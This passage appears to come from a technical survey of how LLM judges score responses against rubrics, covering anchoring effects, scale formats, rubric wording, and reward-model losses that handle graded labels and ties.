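Simple instructions did not solve the problem. On the summary, telling GPT-4.1 to disregard earlier scores left the total drop about the same, at 0.46 points compared with 0.43 without the instruction, although the size of the earlier score no longer mattered. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63 points.

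The effect also appears with categories instead of numbers. Kapetanovic and colleagues used 441 messages from a company's system for checking marketing campaigns, which people had sorted into three classes. When the system's original label was wrong, GPT-4.1 chose the right one 21.6% of the time without seeing the wrong label and 11.3% of the time when it was in the prompt. Showing GPT-4.1 a wrong label made it switch to that label on 10.2% of the messages it had classified correctly. A warning helped here, and accuracy was 74.4% with or without the wrong label. Since the same warning failed on the summary, leaving earlier scores out of the prompt is the safer choice.

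### Effects in stronger judges

Reversal affected gpt-5.4 about as much as it affected most of the other judges. Its deficit averaged about 0.05 over the five tests, compared with 0.05 to 0.07 for four of the others and about 0.20 for Gemma-4-31B and gpt-4o-mini. It was zero on JudgeBench, 0.017 on RewardBench and 0.042 on both SummEval and BiGGen-Bench. On MT-Bench, which uses a ten-point scale, it was 0.155, the third largest among the seven judges. The intervals around the commercial models' results are several times wider than those around the open models' results, so Kim and colleagues seem to have scored far fewer responses with the commercial models. The smaller deficits could therefore be due to chance, though the one on MT-Bench is less likely to be.

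A preference for options in a certain position looks more like a weakness of particular models. GPT-OSS-120B showed almost no such preference. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tested newer models on answering questions rather than scoring responses, and found that changing which letter stood for which verdict made no difference. The order of the options had little effect on most models, but it shifted gpt-5-mini's answers by up to 23 percentage points. The direction of the shift depended on how the question was asked, so a developer could not correct for it by always putting the same option first.

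Earlier scores are the clearest case of a systematic effect that persists in stronger models. They shifted most judges in the same direction, and the shift was largest in absolute terms for two of the strongest models in the experiment. All of these judges are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may behave differently. A developer can test a new judge by having it score a few hundred responses twice with the normal rubric, twice with the reversed one and twice with the levels in a different order. The rubric would need changing only if scores differed more between versions of the rubric than between identical runs.

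## Short labels and full descriptions of each score

A developer has to decide how much to write beside each number on a rating scale. The table gives three versions of a five-point scale for the principle on admitting uncertainty.

| Score | Labels at the ends only | A phrase for every point | A description of every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | complies | fully complies | Nothing is uncertain, or the answer says what is and concludes no more than the evidence allows |
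| 4 | | mostly complies | Says what is uncertain, but the conclusion is slightly too firm |
| 3 | | partly complies | Says what is uncertain, but only after a flat conclusion that ignores it |
| 2 | | mostly violates | Hedges in general terms without saying what is uncertain |
| 1 | violates | clearly violates | Presents a doubtful claim as fact, with no hedge |

Suppose the assistant answers the melatonin question with "Probably, but everyone is different, so ask your doctor." A judge using the first scale might give this a 4, because it sounds cautious and the scale doesn't define a 4. On the second scale, a 3 seems reasonable, since the answer hedges but doesn't mention the evidence. On the third, it should get a 2, because it fits the description of a 2 almost exactly. A developer who keeps every response that scores 3 or more would keep this one on the first two scales and reject it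 on the third.

The principle doesn't settle whether a general hedge counts as admitting uncertainty, but whoever wrote the third scale decided that it doesn't. Full descriptions make a score easier to interpret, but they can add requirements that the principle's writers never intended.

Full descriptions still leave some judgments open, such as whether a conclusion is "slightly" too firm. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) discusses a rubric that OpenAI proposed for detecting political bias in ChatGPT. The rubric is detailed, but it relies on terms such as "legitimate viewpoints", which different political traditions understand differently.

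Some developers describe only some of the scores. *PersonalPlan* (2026), on a system that plans programming lessons, describes scores of 5, 3 and 1 and leaves 2 and 4 for responses in between. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), on a family of language models, describes every score because the developers wanted to know what each one meant. While writing the descriptions, they found that they couldn't divide some criteria into five levels that even experts could apply accurately, so they scored those criteria yes or no. Trying to describe every score is an easy way to find out whether a scale has too many points.

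Long descriptions also cost more to use. As *RubriX* (2026) points out, a judge has to process the whole rubric again for every response.

### Behaviour as an anchor in staff appraisal

Employers had the same difficulty with supervisors, who might disagree about what "good" work was. Patricia Smith and Lorne Kendall addressed this in *Retranslation of Expectations* (1963). Working with head nurses, they replaced the adjectives on a scale with short examples of what a nurse at each level might do. Researchers later called this format a *behaviourally anchored rating scale*.

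Much of the work went into choosing the examples. One group of nurses named the qualities that matter and wrote examples of good, middling and poor behaviour for each. A second group saw the examples without headings and sorted them by which quality they showed. Smith and Kendall dropped the examples that people sorted differently. Nurses then rated how good the behaviour was in each remaining example, and only examples that got similar ratings from different nurses went on the scale.

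A developer could use this procedure to test a rubric by shuffling the five descriptions in the third column above, removing their numbers, and asking several people or several judges to put them in order. If they often swapped the descriptions for 2 and 3, the developer would need to rewrite them before using the rubric.

Later reviews found that the method brought little benefit for so much effort. Schwab, Heneman and DeCotiis concluded in 1975 that the format had no consistent advantage over simpler ones, for instance in reducing lenient ratings. In 1980 Landy and Farr suggested a moratorium on research into rating formats because the choice of format seemed to matter so little.

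One reason may be that supervisors often know what a 2 means but avoid giving it out of kindness, which better descriptions can't change. *When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) reanalysed an experiment in which people rated online workers from 0 to 100. They gave about 9.7 points more for the same observed performance when they knew that the rating would set the worker's bonus. GPT-5-mini received the same information, but the bonus made no difference to its ratings. If model judges are lenient, it must be for some other reason.

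### Lenient ratings under general labels

GPT-5-mini was lenient in other tests. Rilke and Sliwka, economists at WHU and the University of Cologne, asked it to rate the 2024 performance of S&P 500 chief executives on two scales. One had general labels, from "unsatisfactory" to "outstanding". The other defined each score by rank, with a 5 for the best fifth, a 4 for the next fifth and so on. The table shows the share of executives who received each score.

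| Score | General labels | Levels defined by rank |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2.2% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 36.8% | 33.6% |
| 3 | 60.6% | 49.3% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 0.2% |

The first column could be accurate, since most heads of large companies may well meet expectations, but the second can't be, because each level should contain about 20% of the executives. Defining the levels spread the ratings out, but mostly upwards, raising the average from 3.41 to 3.57 when it should have been 3.

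Rilke and Sliwka then had the model rate three or five executives in one prompt. This spread the ratings further, but even in groups of five, only 0.8% of executives fell in the bottom fifth. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned to be lenient from text about business leaders, which is seldom harsh. The model may also have had too little information about many of the executives to rank them.

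Two further experiments gave the model more information. In one, GPT-5-mini wrote applications for three junior jobs at five levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them without knowing the intended level. With general labels and one application per prompt, the ratings differed from the intended level by 0.75 points on average. Defining the levels by rank reduced this error only to 0.68, while keeping the general labels and rating five applications together reduced it to 0.51. The intended level is an approximate standard, because the model may not have written each application at exactly the requested quality.

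In the other experiment, the model rated workers who had typed out text from hard-to-read images. It was given each worker's result on one page, along with the average and spread for all workers. With general labels, 56.5% of workers still got the middle score. With levels defined by rank, each level contained 16% to 22% of workers, close to the correct 20%, even though the model rated one worker at a time.

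The definitions by rank were nearly the same for the executives and the typists, but they worked well only when the prompt contained the facts needed to apply them. A description in a rubric should likewise refer to something the judge can find in the response, such as a statement of what is uncertain. Ranks are a poor model for written principles. If every response complies, they all deserve a 5, and a judge that had to put a fifth of them at the bottom would have to invent violations.

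### When extra wording helps

In 2023, Seungone Kim, Jamin Shin and colleagues trained Prometheus, an open judge, on rubrics that describe each score. It performed worse when they left the rubrics out of its training, but its performance dropped most when they left out the reference answers. Prometheus was built on Llama 2, and ordinary models have since overtaken it, so these results are weak evidence of what current judges need.

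Worked examples are one way to add detail. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' scores for school essays with scores from people who had used the original rubrics. The judges received extra context and three scored examples (high, medium and low). For one set of essays, these additions raised GPT-4o's agreement with people, measured by Kendall's tau, by 0.05 to 0.11 on all five criteria. The same additions did not improve Llama 3.1 70B's agreement on any criterion, and its tau fell by up to 0.04.

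More examples can help. The rubric for an overall score of these essays came with many examples, and cutting them to three lowered GPT-4o's tau from 0.437 to 0.387.

Clearer wording can also make judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested this with five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna. They split existing rubrics into smaller criteria and found the ones on which the judges disagreed most. A model without access to human ratings then rewrote the disputed criteria, using the judges' explanations and, where possible, examples that all five judges had passed or failed.

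On news summaries, the rewriting raised agreement among the judges from a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.58 to 0.65. Agreement with experts didn't measurably change (Kendall's tau differed by −0.007). On medical conversations and chat responses, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

As a control, Han and Kim had the same model rewrite an equal number of criteria chosen at random from the less disputed ones. On the summaries, this did little to improve agreement among the judges, but agreement with experts was slightly higher than after the targeted rewriting (0.516 versus 0.494). The difference could be due to chance, but it would make sense if the targeted rewriting settled open questions in a way that fit the judges' scoring but not the experts'. Similarly, with the melatonin scale, five judges might all give the general hedge a 2 once the description specifies that score, while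 people still think it deserves a 4.

Adding detail to a rubric can make a judge much less accurate. For *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND report, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) had a model expand existing rubrics with more explicit rules, examples and a role for the judge to play. This made little difference on school essays, where GPT-4.1's average error went from 13.4% of the score range to 13.1%. On HarmBench, which tests whether a response carries out a harmful request, errors rose from 10–15% to 44–52%. Four of the five judges ended up with almost exactly the same error, so the new rubric may have led them to give nearly every response the same score. That would be a problem with one rubric rather than with detail in general, but a developer would notice it only by checking the scores.

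The survey by Chen and colleagues describes a similar failure. On JudgeBench, a test in which judges choose between two responses, GPT-4o was right 55.6% of the time with no rubric and 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written carelessly.

### One rubric or a list of items

A score can also be the number of items in an atomic rubric that the response satisfies. Dev and colleagues recommend a single rubric as the default and report that it reduced errors by 9 to 25 percentage points. That figure compares stronger judges with weaker ones, such as Prometheus and GPT-4.1 nano, that used the same single rubric, so it doesn't show how the single rubric compares with other formats.

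Two tests compared the formats. One has 48 answers to biology questions, each with its own list of 1 to 22 required items. The other has records of AI agents trying to order DNA from a supplier, scored from 0 to 6. The judge either gave one overall score or decided on each item in a separate call, with a program adding up the results. The table gives the average distance between the judge's scores and the experts' scores, as a share of the scoring range.

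| Judge | Biology, one score | Biology, item by item | DNA orders, one score | DNA orders, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 14.4% | 3.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.1% | 14.6% | 4.5% | 7.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 15.2% | 13.6% | 4.1% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 17.5% | 14.8% | 10.5% | 13.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.3% | 15.5% | 6.0% | 8.1% |

On the biology answers, scoring by items helped the three smaller models and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Dev and colleagues suggest that small models have trouble handling many criteria at once. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance, though the difference for Claude 3.5 Haiku is large. On the DNA orders, every judge was more accurate with the single score. None of these models reasons before answering, and all are much less capable than current models.

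Newer tests give mixed results on whether separate calls make verdicts more accurate. In *RubricEval* (2026), which tests how well judges check whether a response followed instructions, a GPT judge was right 82.2% of the time when it judged one item per call and 70.4% when it judged the whole checklist at once. For a Qwen judge, the figures were 77.4% and 69.9%. Writing out reasoning first helped about as much, adding 7 to 9 points. But *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found almost no difference on a set of chemistry answers, where judging the whole rubric at once changed the accuracy of three judges by between −0.9 and +2.2 points.

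The benefit of items may depend on what the judge is looking for. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) tested whether judges could detect errors in the work of AI research agents. Judges found more errors when they judged specific aspects than when they judged the whole, possibly because one local error has little effect on an overall impression. The difference was more than 30 percentage points in several settings. Adding a rubric had less consistent effects. Strong judges that reasoned first gained most from a rubric when they checked final reports, but the results for checking the research process were mixed.

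Accurate verdicts on individual items can still add up to a score that people would reject. Suppose a checklist for the uncertainty principle has three items: the response mentions the gap in the evidence, avoids a firm conclusion, and contains no false statements about studies. The response with a flat yes and a late caveat passes the first and third items and scores two out of three. Someone who thinks the flat yes could mislead a user might consider that far too high. Weighting the items can reduce the problem, but the developer then has to justify the weights.

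In a possible example from Dev and colleagues, GPT-4.1's error rose from 9.8% to 23.5% after a model split the HarmBench rubric into weighted criteria and subcriteria. The human score is the number of people, out of three, who said that the response carried out the harmful request. A response gets the maximum score if all three said so, but it might still fail to meet some of the subcriteria.

Chen and colleagues cite a more extreme case from legal work, in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of only 0.150 with the correct quality ranking, while direct comparisons of two documents reached 0.908. Rubric items therefore suit principles made up of separate requirements better than ones that require weighing one consideration against another.

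### Changing the words without changing the standard

Rewriting an anchor should change the scores when it changes what a response must do to earn them, but not when it only rewords the same requirement. If the anchor for a 4 is "mostly complies", changing it to "largely complies" should make no difference, but changing it to "complies apart from trivial lapses" makes a 4 harder to earn.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both kinds of change. They had LLM judges read records of what AI agents had done and label each agent's behavior safe or unsafe under a written policy. They varied the policy's wording but kept the records the same. Since the judges only chose between safe and unsafe, the study concerns the wording of the standard, not the labels on a scale.

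One clause in the policy shows what they reworded: "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." They made three kinds of change that were supposed to preserve its meaning:

- **Grammar:** the clause became passive, so that private information "must not be shared by the agent".
- **Vocabulary:** the agent "is prohibited from disclosing confidential data without confirmed consent".
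- **Place of the exception:** the clause first says that sharing is acceptable with verified authorization, and then that sharing without it is a violation.

Three people had to agree that each rewording preserved six features of the policy, including its exceptions and the strength of the obligation. Some readers might still object that "confidential data" is narrower than "private information", or that the last version grants a permission that the original only implied.

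Two other changes were meant to alter the standard. One softened "must not" to "should avoid". The other replaced a strict version of the whole policy with a lenient one. The strict version told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient version told it to lean towards "safe".

Weng and colleagues allowed for ordinary variation by subtracting the share of verdicts that differ between identical runs, as Kim and colleagues did when they reversed scales. The table gives the remainder as "extra changes". A negative figure means that rewording changed fewer verdicts than repeating an identical run. The last column gives all changes, with nothing subtracted.

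| Judge | Differed between identical runs | Extra changes, same meaning | Extra changes, "should avoid" | Changed from strict to lenient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 1.0% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 4.9% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | −2.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 6.1% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 1.2% | 59.0% |

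Rewording that kept the meaning clearly affected three of the five judges. Moving the exception was the most disruptive change for DeepSeek (9.1%) and Claude Haiku (6.4%), and changing the grammar was the most disruptive for Gemini (10.4%). GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest judge in the test, showed no extra changes.

In the study by Weng and colleagues, the strict and lenient policies changed between a third and two-thirds of verdicts, many times more than neutral rewording did. All but one of those 516 changes went from unsafe to safe, as they should have. For these policies, the figures don't support the study's conclusion that judges respond to meaningful and meaningless changes with comparable strength and can't tell them apart. Chen and colleagues also overstate the findings when they cite the study in their survey as evidence that judges broadly fail to respond properly to changes of threshold.

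Replacing "must not" with "should avoid" weakens the requirement, but it changed about as few verdicts as neutral rewording did. The lenient policy had a large effect, probably in part because it also included instructions for doubtful cases. A developer who wants a stricter or milder judge should therefore state how to decide borderline cases rather than rely on a single verb.

However, a changed verdict isn't always worse. In one of the study's examples, an agent correctly refuses a clearly illegal request, and the judge labels its behaviour unsafe every time. After the exception moves to the front of the policy, the judge labels it safe. Weng and colleagues count this change as a failure because the exception had nothing to do with the case. The new verdict seems right, but it still shouldn't have depended on how the policy was worded.

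Results for one policy may not carry over to another. When Weng and colleagues repeated the test with a second policy, neutral rewording changed 0.5% to 6.1% of verdicts beyond the usual variation. Rewording the first policy had affected GPT-5.4-mini least of the four smaller judges, but rewording the second affected it most.

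## Reward models trained on graded labels

Suppose a judge scores two answers to the melatonin question 5 and 1, and two answers to another question 4 and 3. A developer who records only which answer scored higher gets the same kind of training pair from both questions. If the second two scores had been 4 and 4, the developer would probably have discarded the pair. Researchers have proposed several ways to keep more of this information by training a reward model on the size of the gap and on ties. But most of their experiments use labels from people or from another reward model, and a judge's scores may have different faults.

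### The loss for yes-or-no preferences

The usual method uses a model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the form that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives, each response has a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. If each strength is e^r, where r is the response's reward, then:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^−d), where d = reward of A − reward of B

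Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding 10 to every reward doesn't change it.

To train the reward model, developers minimise a loss that is high when the model assigns a low probability to the recorded preference. If A is the preferred response, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(d)

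The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.31 when A's reward is higher by 1, and 1.31 when it is lower by 1. It never reaches zero, so training keeps pushing the rewards apart, just as strongly for a pair scored 4 and 3 as for a pair scored 5 and 1.

### Labels between 0 and 1

A graded version replaces the yes-or-no preference with a label z between 0 and 1. A 1 means that A is clearly better, a 0 means that B is, and a tie is 0.5:

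loss = −z × log σ(d) − (1 − z) × log σ(−d)

When z is 1, this is the standard loss. For any label strictly between 0 and 1, there is a difference in reward at which training stops pushing:

d = log[z / (1 − z)]

The loss is lowest at a reward difference of 1.1 for a label of 0.75, and at a difference of 0 for a tie. If the model gives two tied responses rewards that differ by 2, the loss is 1.13, compared with 0.69 for equal rewards. Anthropic used soft labels like these in Constitutional AI, an early method for training assistants on written principles.

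Under this loss, a tie counts as half a win and half a loss. *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* notes that this breaks the model's assumption that every comparison has one of two outcomes. Counting ties this way can still work well in practice when the goal is to estimate strengths, as it is for a reward model, and not the probability of each outcome.

A developer who starts from a judge's scores also has to decide what z should be. One simple rule is:

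z = 0.5 + (score of A − score of B) / (2 × width of the range)

On a scale of 1 to 5, a pair of texts scored 5 and 1 gets a label of 1, and a pair scored 4 and 3 gets 0.625. The rule treats every step on the scale as equal.

### How a scale produces ties

Suppose two responses have qualities of 0.66 and 0.84 on a scale of 0 to 1. On a scale of 1 to 5 these become 3.64 and 4.36, so a judge that rounds to whole numbers gives both responses a 4 and the difference between them is lost. On a scale of 0 to 10 they become 6.6 and 8.4, which round to 7 and 8. Comparing the two responses with others doesn't recover the difference lost on the 1 to 5 scale, because responses with the same score get the same label against any third response.

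A longer scale helps less when many responses get the top score. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 78.9% of scores were at the maximum. If scores were independent, about 62% of pairs would tie there. But training pairs consist of two responses to the same prompt, so their scores are probably related. If every response got the maximum on 60% of prompts, and about 47% of responses did on the rest, the overall share would still be 78.9%, but 69% of pairs would tie at the top.

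Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026), in *The Format is the Filter*, measured ties directly. Three judges scored 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts in several formats, using the same criteria for each. The table gives the range across the judges for three of the formats. The last column shows how often a judge's top-scoring response was also the one GPT-4 had rated highest, with ties broken at random.

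| Format | Two random responses tie | Top score for a prompt is tied | Same top response as GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 50% to 58% | 77% to 78% | 48% to 51% |
| 1 to 5 | 24% to 30% | 60% to 66% | 48% to 58% |
| 0 to 100 | 10% to 14% | 40% to 47% | 54% to 62% |

Picking a response at random would match GPT-4 36% of the time, so all three formats carry some information, and the longest carries the most. The gain is much smaller than one would expect from the number of points. The judges used only 33 to 37 of the 101 possible scores, and at least three-quarters of the scores they gave were multiples of five. By one measure, a scale of 0 to 100 was equivalent to about seven to ten equally used levels, compared with three or four for a scale of 1 to 5.

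Tau-b, a common measure of rank agreement, can hide this advantage because it is a variant of Kendall's tau that uses a smaller divisor when a rater ties many pairs. Suppose the correct order is A, B, C, and a judge accepts A and B but rejects C. The judge orders two of the three pairs correctly and ties the third, so plain tau is 2/3, while tau-b is about 0.82. Yet a program that uses these verdicts to pick the best response has to choose between A and B at random, so it picks A only half the time. Of the three formats in the table, accept-or-reject had the highest tau-b for two of the three judges but the lowest plain tau for all three judges.

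### Dropping ties or keeping them

Dropping ties shrinks the training set. If 62% of pairs tie, a developer who pays for 100,000 scored pairs is left with 38,000. The remaining pairs are also unrepresentative, because their differences were large enough to show on the scale. The reward model is therefore trained on no examples of responses that are about equally good.

*Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) analyses the resulting bias in the strength of the learned preferences, though it had no human data with real ties to test on. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which trains a reward model for generated video, reports that the standard loss often gives tied items sizeably different rewards. An assistant trained with such a reward model will learn to produce whatever feature earns the extra reward.

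Keeping a tie as 0.5 trains the model to give both responses similar rewards, which is useful when they really are equally good. For example, if "56" and "The answer is 56" both comply fully with the principle on uncertainty, a tie trains the model not to raise or lower the reward for the extra words.

Many of a judge's ties are not of this kind. In Landesberg's experiment, the judge's scores tied about two-thirds of pairs, but the reference labels tied only 16.1%. The judge also directly compared 3,662 pairs that its scores had tied and the reference labels had not, with 78.5% accuracy. Labelling all these pairs 0.5 would train a reward model to ignore differences that the judge could detect.

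A developer could therefore have the judge compare tied responses directly, and use 0.5 only if that comparison is also a tie. Averaging scores over the judge's probabilities, as Wang and colleagues did, breaks many of the ties with less computation.

### Two, three and five levels

In *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested whether finer labels lead to more accurate reward models. They assume that the average label for a pair of responses equals the share of people who would prefer the first, however many levels the scale has. They call this the "wisdom of the crowd", after a contest Francis Galton described in 1907, in which the average of 787 guesses at the weight of an ox was 1,197 pounds, one pound below the true weight.

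On this assumption, "slightly better" should mean that 75% of people would prefer the response, and Liu, Pan and colleagues suggest telling annotators so. But people normally use the phrase for the size of a difference. If two responses are identical except that one has a typo, nearly everyone will prefer the one without it, but only slightly. The label should be close to 1 if it measures the share of people who prefer the response, and perhaps 0.75 if it measures the size of the difference. A judge's scores have the same ambiguity, because a 5 and a 4 may reflect a small difference detected with high confidence.

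If the assumption holds, finer labels are less noisy. When a label falls at random on the nearest level above or below the true share p, in proportions that average to p, its variance is:

variance = (level above − p) × (p − level below)

Suppose 70% of people prefer response A. A yes-or-no label is 1 in 70% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21. With a tie option, the label is 1 in 40% of cases and 0.5 in 60%, and the variance is 0.06. With levels at 0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1, the variance is 0.02. The average label is 0.7 each time, so all three would lead to the same reward model with unlimited data, but the less noisy labels should produce a better one when data is limited. Liu, Pan and colleagues prove a version of this using Rademacher complexity, a measure of how easily a class of models can fit random noise.

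Their experiment created labels this way. The true shares came from an *oracle*, a 27-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same public set of response pairs. Nearly all of its probabilities were close to 1, so they scaled these down to resemble the milder preferences in other datasets. They then drew labels with two, three or five levels and trained two small models five times on each kind. The table gives the average accuracy on held-out pairs from the same data and on RewardBench, which covers different data.

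| Labels | Llama 1B, same data | Llama 1B, RewardBench | Gemma 2B, same data | Gemma 2B, RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two levels | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Exact shares | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |

Llama and Gemma both did better with three levels than with two, and better still with five, except that Gemma did slightly worse with five than with three on held-out pairs from the same data. Most differences on those pairs are smaller than the variation between runs. On RewardBench, going from two levels to three added about 3.5 percentage points for both models. Going from three to five added 0.8 points for Llama and almost nothing for Gemma, so most of the benefit came from the third level, which allows ties.

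A prompted judge can misread the scale, favour certain numbers or misinterpret the descriptions, and the oracle's labels had none of these errors. The experiment also rounded labels at random, which a judge is unlikely to do. If the true share is 0.7 and the options are 0, 0.5 and 1, a judge that picks the nearest option will answer 0.5 every time, and collecting more pairs won't bring the average closer to 0.7. The experiment therefore shows how much finer labels help when their errors average out, which a judge's errors may not do.

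A second experiment kept the number of training pairs at 32,768 and varied the share of ties. Replacing a quarter, half or three-quarters of the decisive pairs with ties improved accuracy on the same data in all six cases, by 0.4 to 1.7 percentage points. On RewardBench, accuracy rose in three cases and fell in three. Training only on ties failed completely, because a model can satisfy every tie by giving all responses the same reward.

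Ties had a clearer effect on overconfidence. Without ties, Gemma's average loss on held-out pairs was 6.48, worse than the 0.69 a model would get by giving each item in a pair a 50% chance of being better. With a quarter of the pairs tied, the loss fell to 0.60. The model ranked most pairs correctly in both cases, but without ties it was extremely confident in its incorrect rankings.

### Learning where the levels lie

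Fixing "slightly better" at 0.75 or 0.8 is a guess about how raters use the phrase. The alternative is to estimate the spacing from the data. The simplest case has only three outcomes, and *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) uses a version that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967. A wins only if its advantage passes a threshold t, and anything between −t and t tends to be a tie:

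P(A wins) = σ(d − t), P(B wins) = σ(−d − t), P(tie) = the remainder

*Reward Lightning* sets the parameter that controls ties to 5, which corresponds to a threshold of log 5, or about 1.6. Two items with equal rewards tie with probability 2/3. Liu, Pan and colleagues object that this approach adds a parameter to tune, covers only three levels, and predicts ties, which is unnecessary for a reward model.

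Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, answer the first two objections by using more thresholds and learning them together with the rewards. They assume that a rater perceives the difference d plus a random error, and reports the level whose thresholds the result falls between. If the error follows the logistic distribution, the chance that the result is below a threshold t is σ(t − d). The chance of any one level is the difference between two such terms:

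P(level) = σ(upper threshold − d) − σ(lower threshold − d)

The lowest level has no lower threshold, so its second term is 0, and the highest has no upper threshold, so its first term is 1. For example, take five levels with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2, and suppose A's reward is higher by 1. "Slightly better" lies between 0.5 and 2, so its probability is:

σ(2 − 1) − σ(0.5 − 1) = 0.731 − 0.378 = 0.353

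The same calculation gives 0.269 for "much better", 0.195 for a tie, 0.135 for "slightly worse" and 0.047 for "much worse". The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the recorded level, so a label of "slightly better" gives a loss of 1.04 here. That loss is lowest when d is 1.25, halfway between the thresholds, so training on this label moves d towards that value.

If all the reward differences already fall between the right thresholds, doubling every reward and threshold lowers the loss without changing which level is predicted to be most likely. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalizing large thresholds. In their most successful version, the thresholds are also symmetric, so that "slightly better" and "slightly worse" are equally far from zero.

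They compared it with three methods that fix the spacing by hand:

- **Margin:** the loss is −log σ(d − m), with a larger m for a stronger preference, such as 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better".
- **Scaling:** the standard loss counts up to three times as much for a strong preference as for a weak one.
- **Soft labels:** each level gets a fixed z, such as 0.95 for the strongest and 0.65 for the weakest.

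All the methods were trained on two sets of human comparisons, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, whose labels have seven levels from −3 to +3. The table shows average accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data and model | Margin | Scaling | Soft labels | Learned thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 80.2% | 75.7% | 72.2% | 84.3% |
| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 74.9% | 80.0% | 69.4% | 77.9% |
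| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 76.8% | 78.1% | 80.7% | 76.8% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 77.1% | 78.1% | 80.5% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 72.7% | 75.6% | 69.9% | 74.9% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 70.7% | 73.0% | 70.0% | 76.4% |

On RewardBench, learned thresholds came first in three of the six settings and beat scaling, the next best method, by an average of 1.7 percentage points. On RM-Bench, they beat the three fixed methods in four settings and led margins, the next best, by an average of 1.0 point. Each result comes from a single training run, so leads of this size are weak evidence for any one method. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) uses scaling, citing earlier work in which scaling beat both the standard loss and margins. In this comparison, scaling beat margins in five of the six settings on RewardBench but in only two on RM-Bench.

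Learned thresholds have a clearer advantage in predicting how strong a preference is. On 448 new comparisons from HelpSteer2, the model trained with them predicted the exact level 29.7% of the time and came within one level 72.5% of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the other reward models after training, and the best of those reached 16.1% and 48.7%. Random guessing among seven levels would be exactly right about 14% of the time.

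Afsharrad and colleagues also conclude that their model's mistakes are much less severe. When the model trained with the standard loss ranked two RewardBench responses wrongly, the rewards differed by 3.8 on average, compared with 0.5 for the model with learned thresholds. But the penalty on thresholds also keeps all the rewards small, so part of the drop could come from the smaller scale. Dividing each model's errors by its typical difference in reward would make the comparison fair.

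### Distortions that thresholds can correct

Learned thresholds can adjust to a judge that uses the levels unevenly. If the judge rarely assigns "much better", the outer threshold moves outwards, and the label then indicates a larger difference in reward than a fixed rule would assume. The thresholds can also correct for a consistently compressed scale. If a judge always used 0 on a signed scale to mean "not toxic", as Jo and colleagues' judges tended to, the differences between its scores would all be half as large, and the thresholds could shrink to match.

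Using separate thresholds for each side can also correct a steady preference for the first or second response, which symmetric thresholds cannot represent. Gondara and colleagues asked judges to compare two responses on a five-level scale from −2 to +2, and swapped the order for 500 pairs. Two judges favoured the second response by 0.33 on average, and the third favoured the first by 0.89. When the third judge compared a response with an identical copy, it called them equal only 42.3% of the time. Showing each pair in both orders would cancel much of this preference before training, but would require a second call.

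Uneven spacing is harder to correct when the labels come from subtracting single scores. Suppose a judge gives a 5 only to outstanding responses but moves from 2 to 3 for a trivial improvement. A pair scored 5 and 4 gets the same label as a pair scored 3 and 2, although the first gap in quality is much larger, and thresholds on the difference cannot separate them. A developer could instead fit thresholds to the single scores, so that the reward model predicts each response's score. The model would then also have to predict differences in score between prompts, which accounted for 74% of the variation in Landesberg's judge scores and don't help to choose between two responses to one prompt.

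Thresholds can't recover a difference that rounding has removed. If a judge gives both responses a 4, the model learns only that their rewards should be close. Thresholds also can't repair a changed order, because a higher reward always makes a better label more likely. If a new scale leads the judge to score confident answers above cautious ones, the reward model will learn to do the same. And because the same thresholds apply to every pair, they can't adjust to a judge that is stricter about one principle than another, unless each principle has its own set.

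### Noisy labels

In one test of their method with damaged labels, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels one level up or down at random. Accuracy on RewardBench was 84.3% with clean labels, 80.8% with three-quarters of the labels moved and 84.6% with all of them moved. They conclude that the learned thresholds absorb systematic bias.

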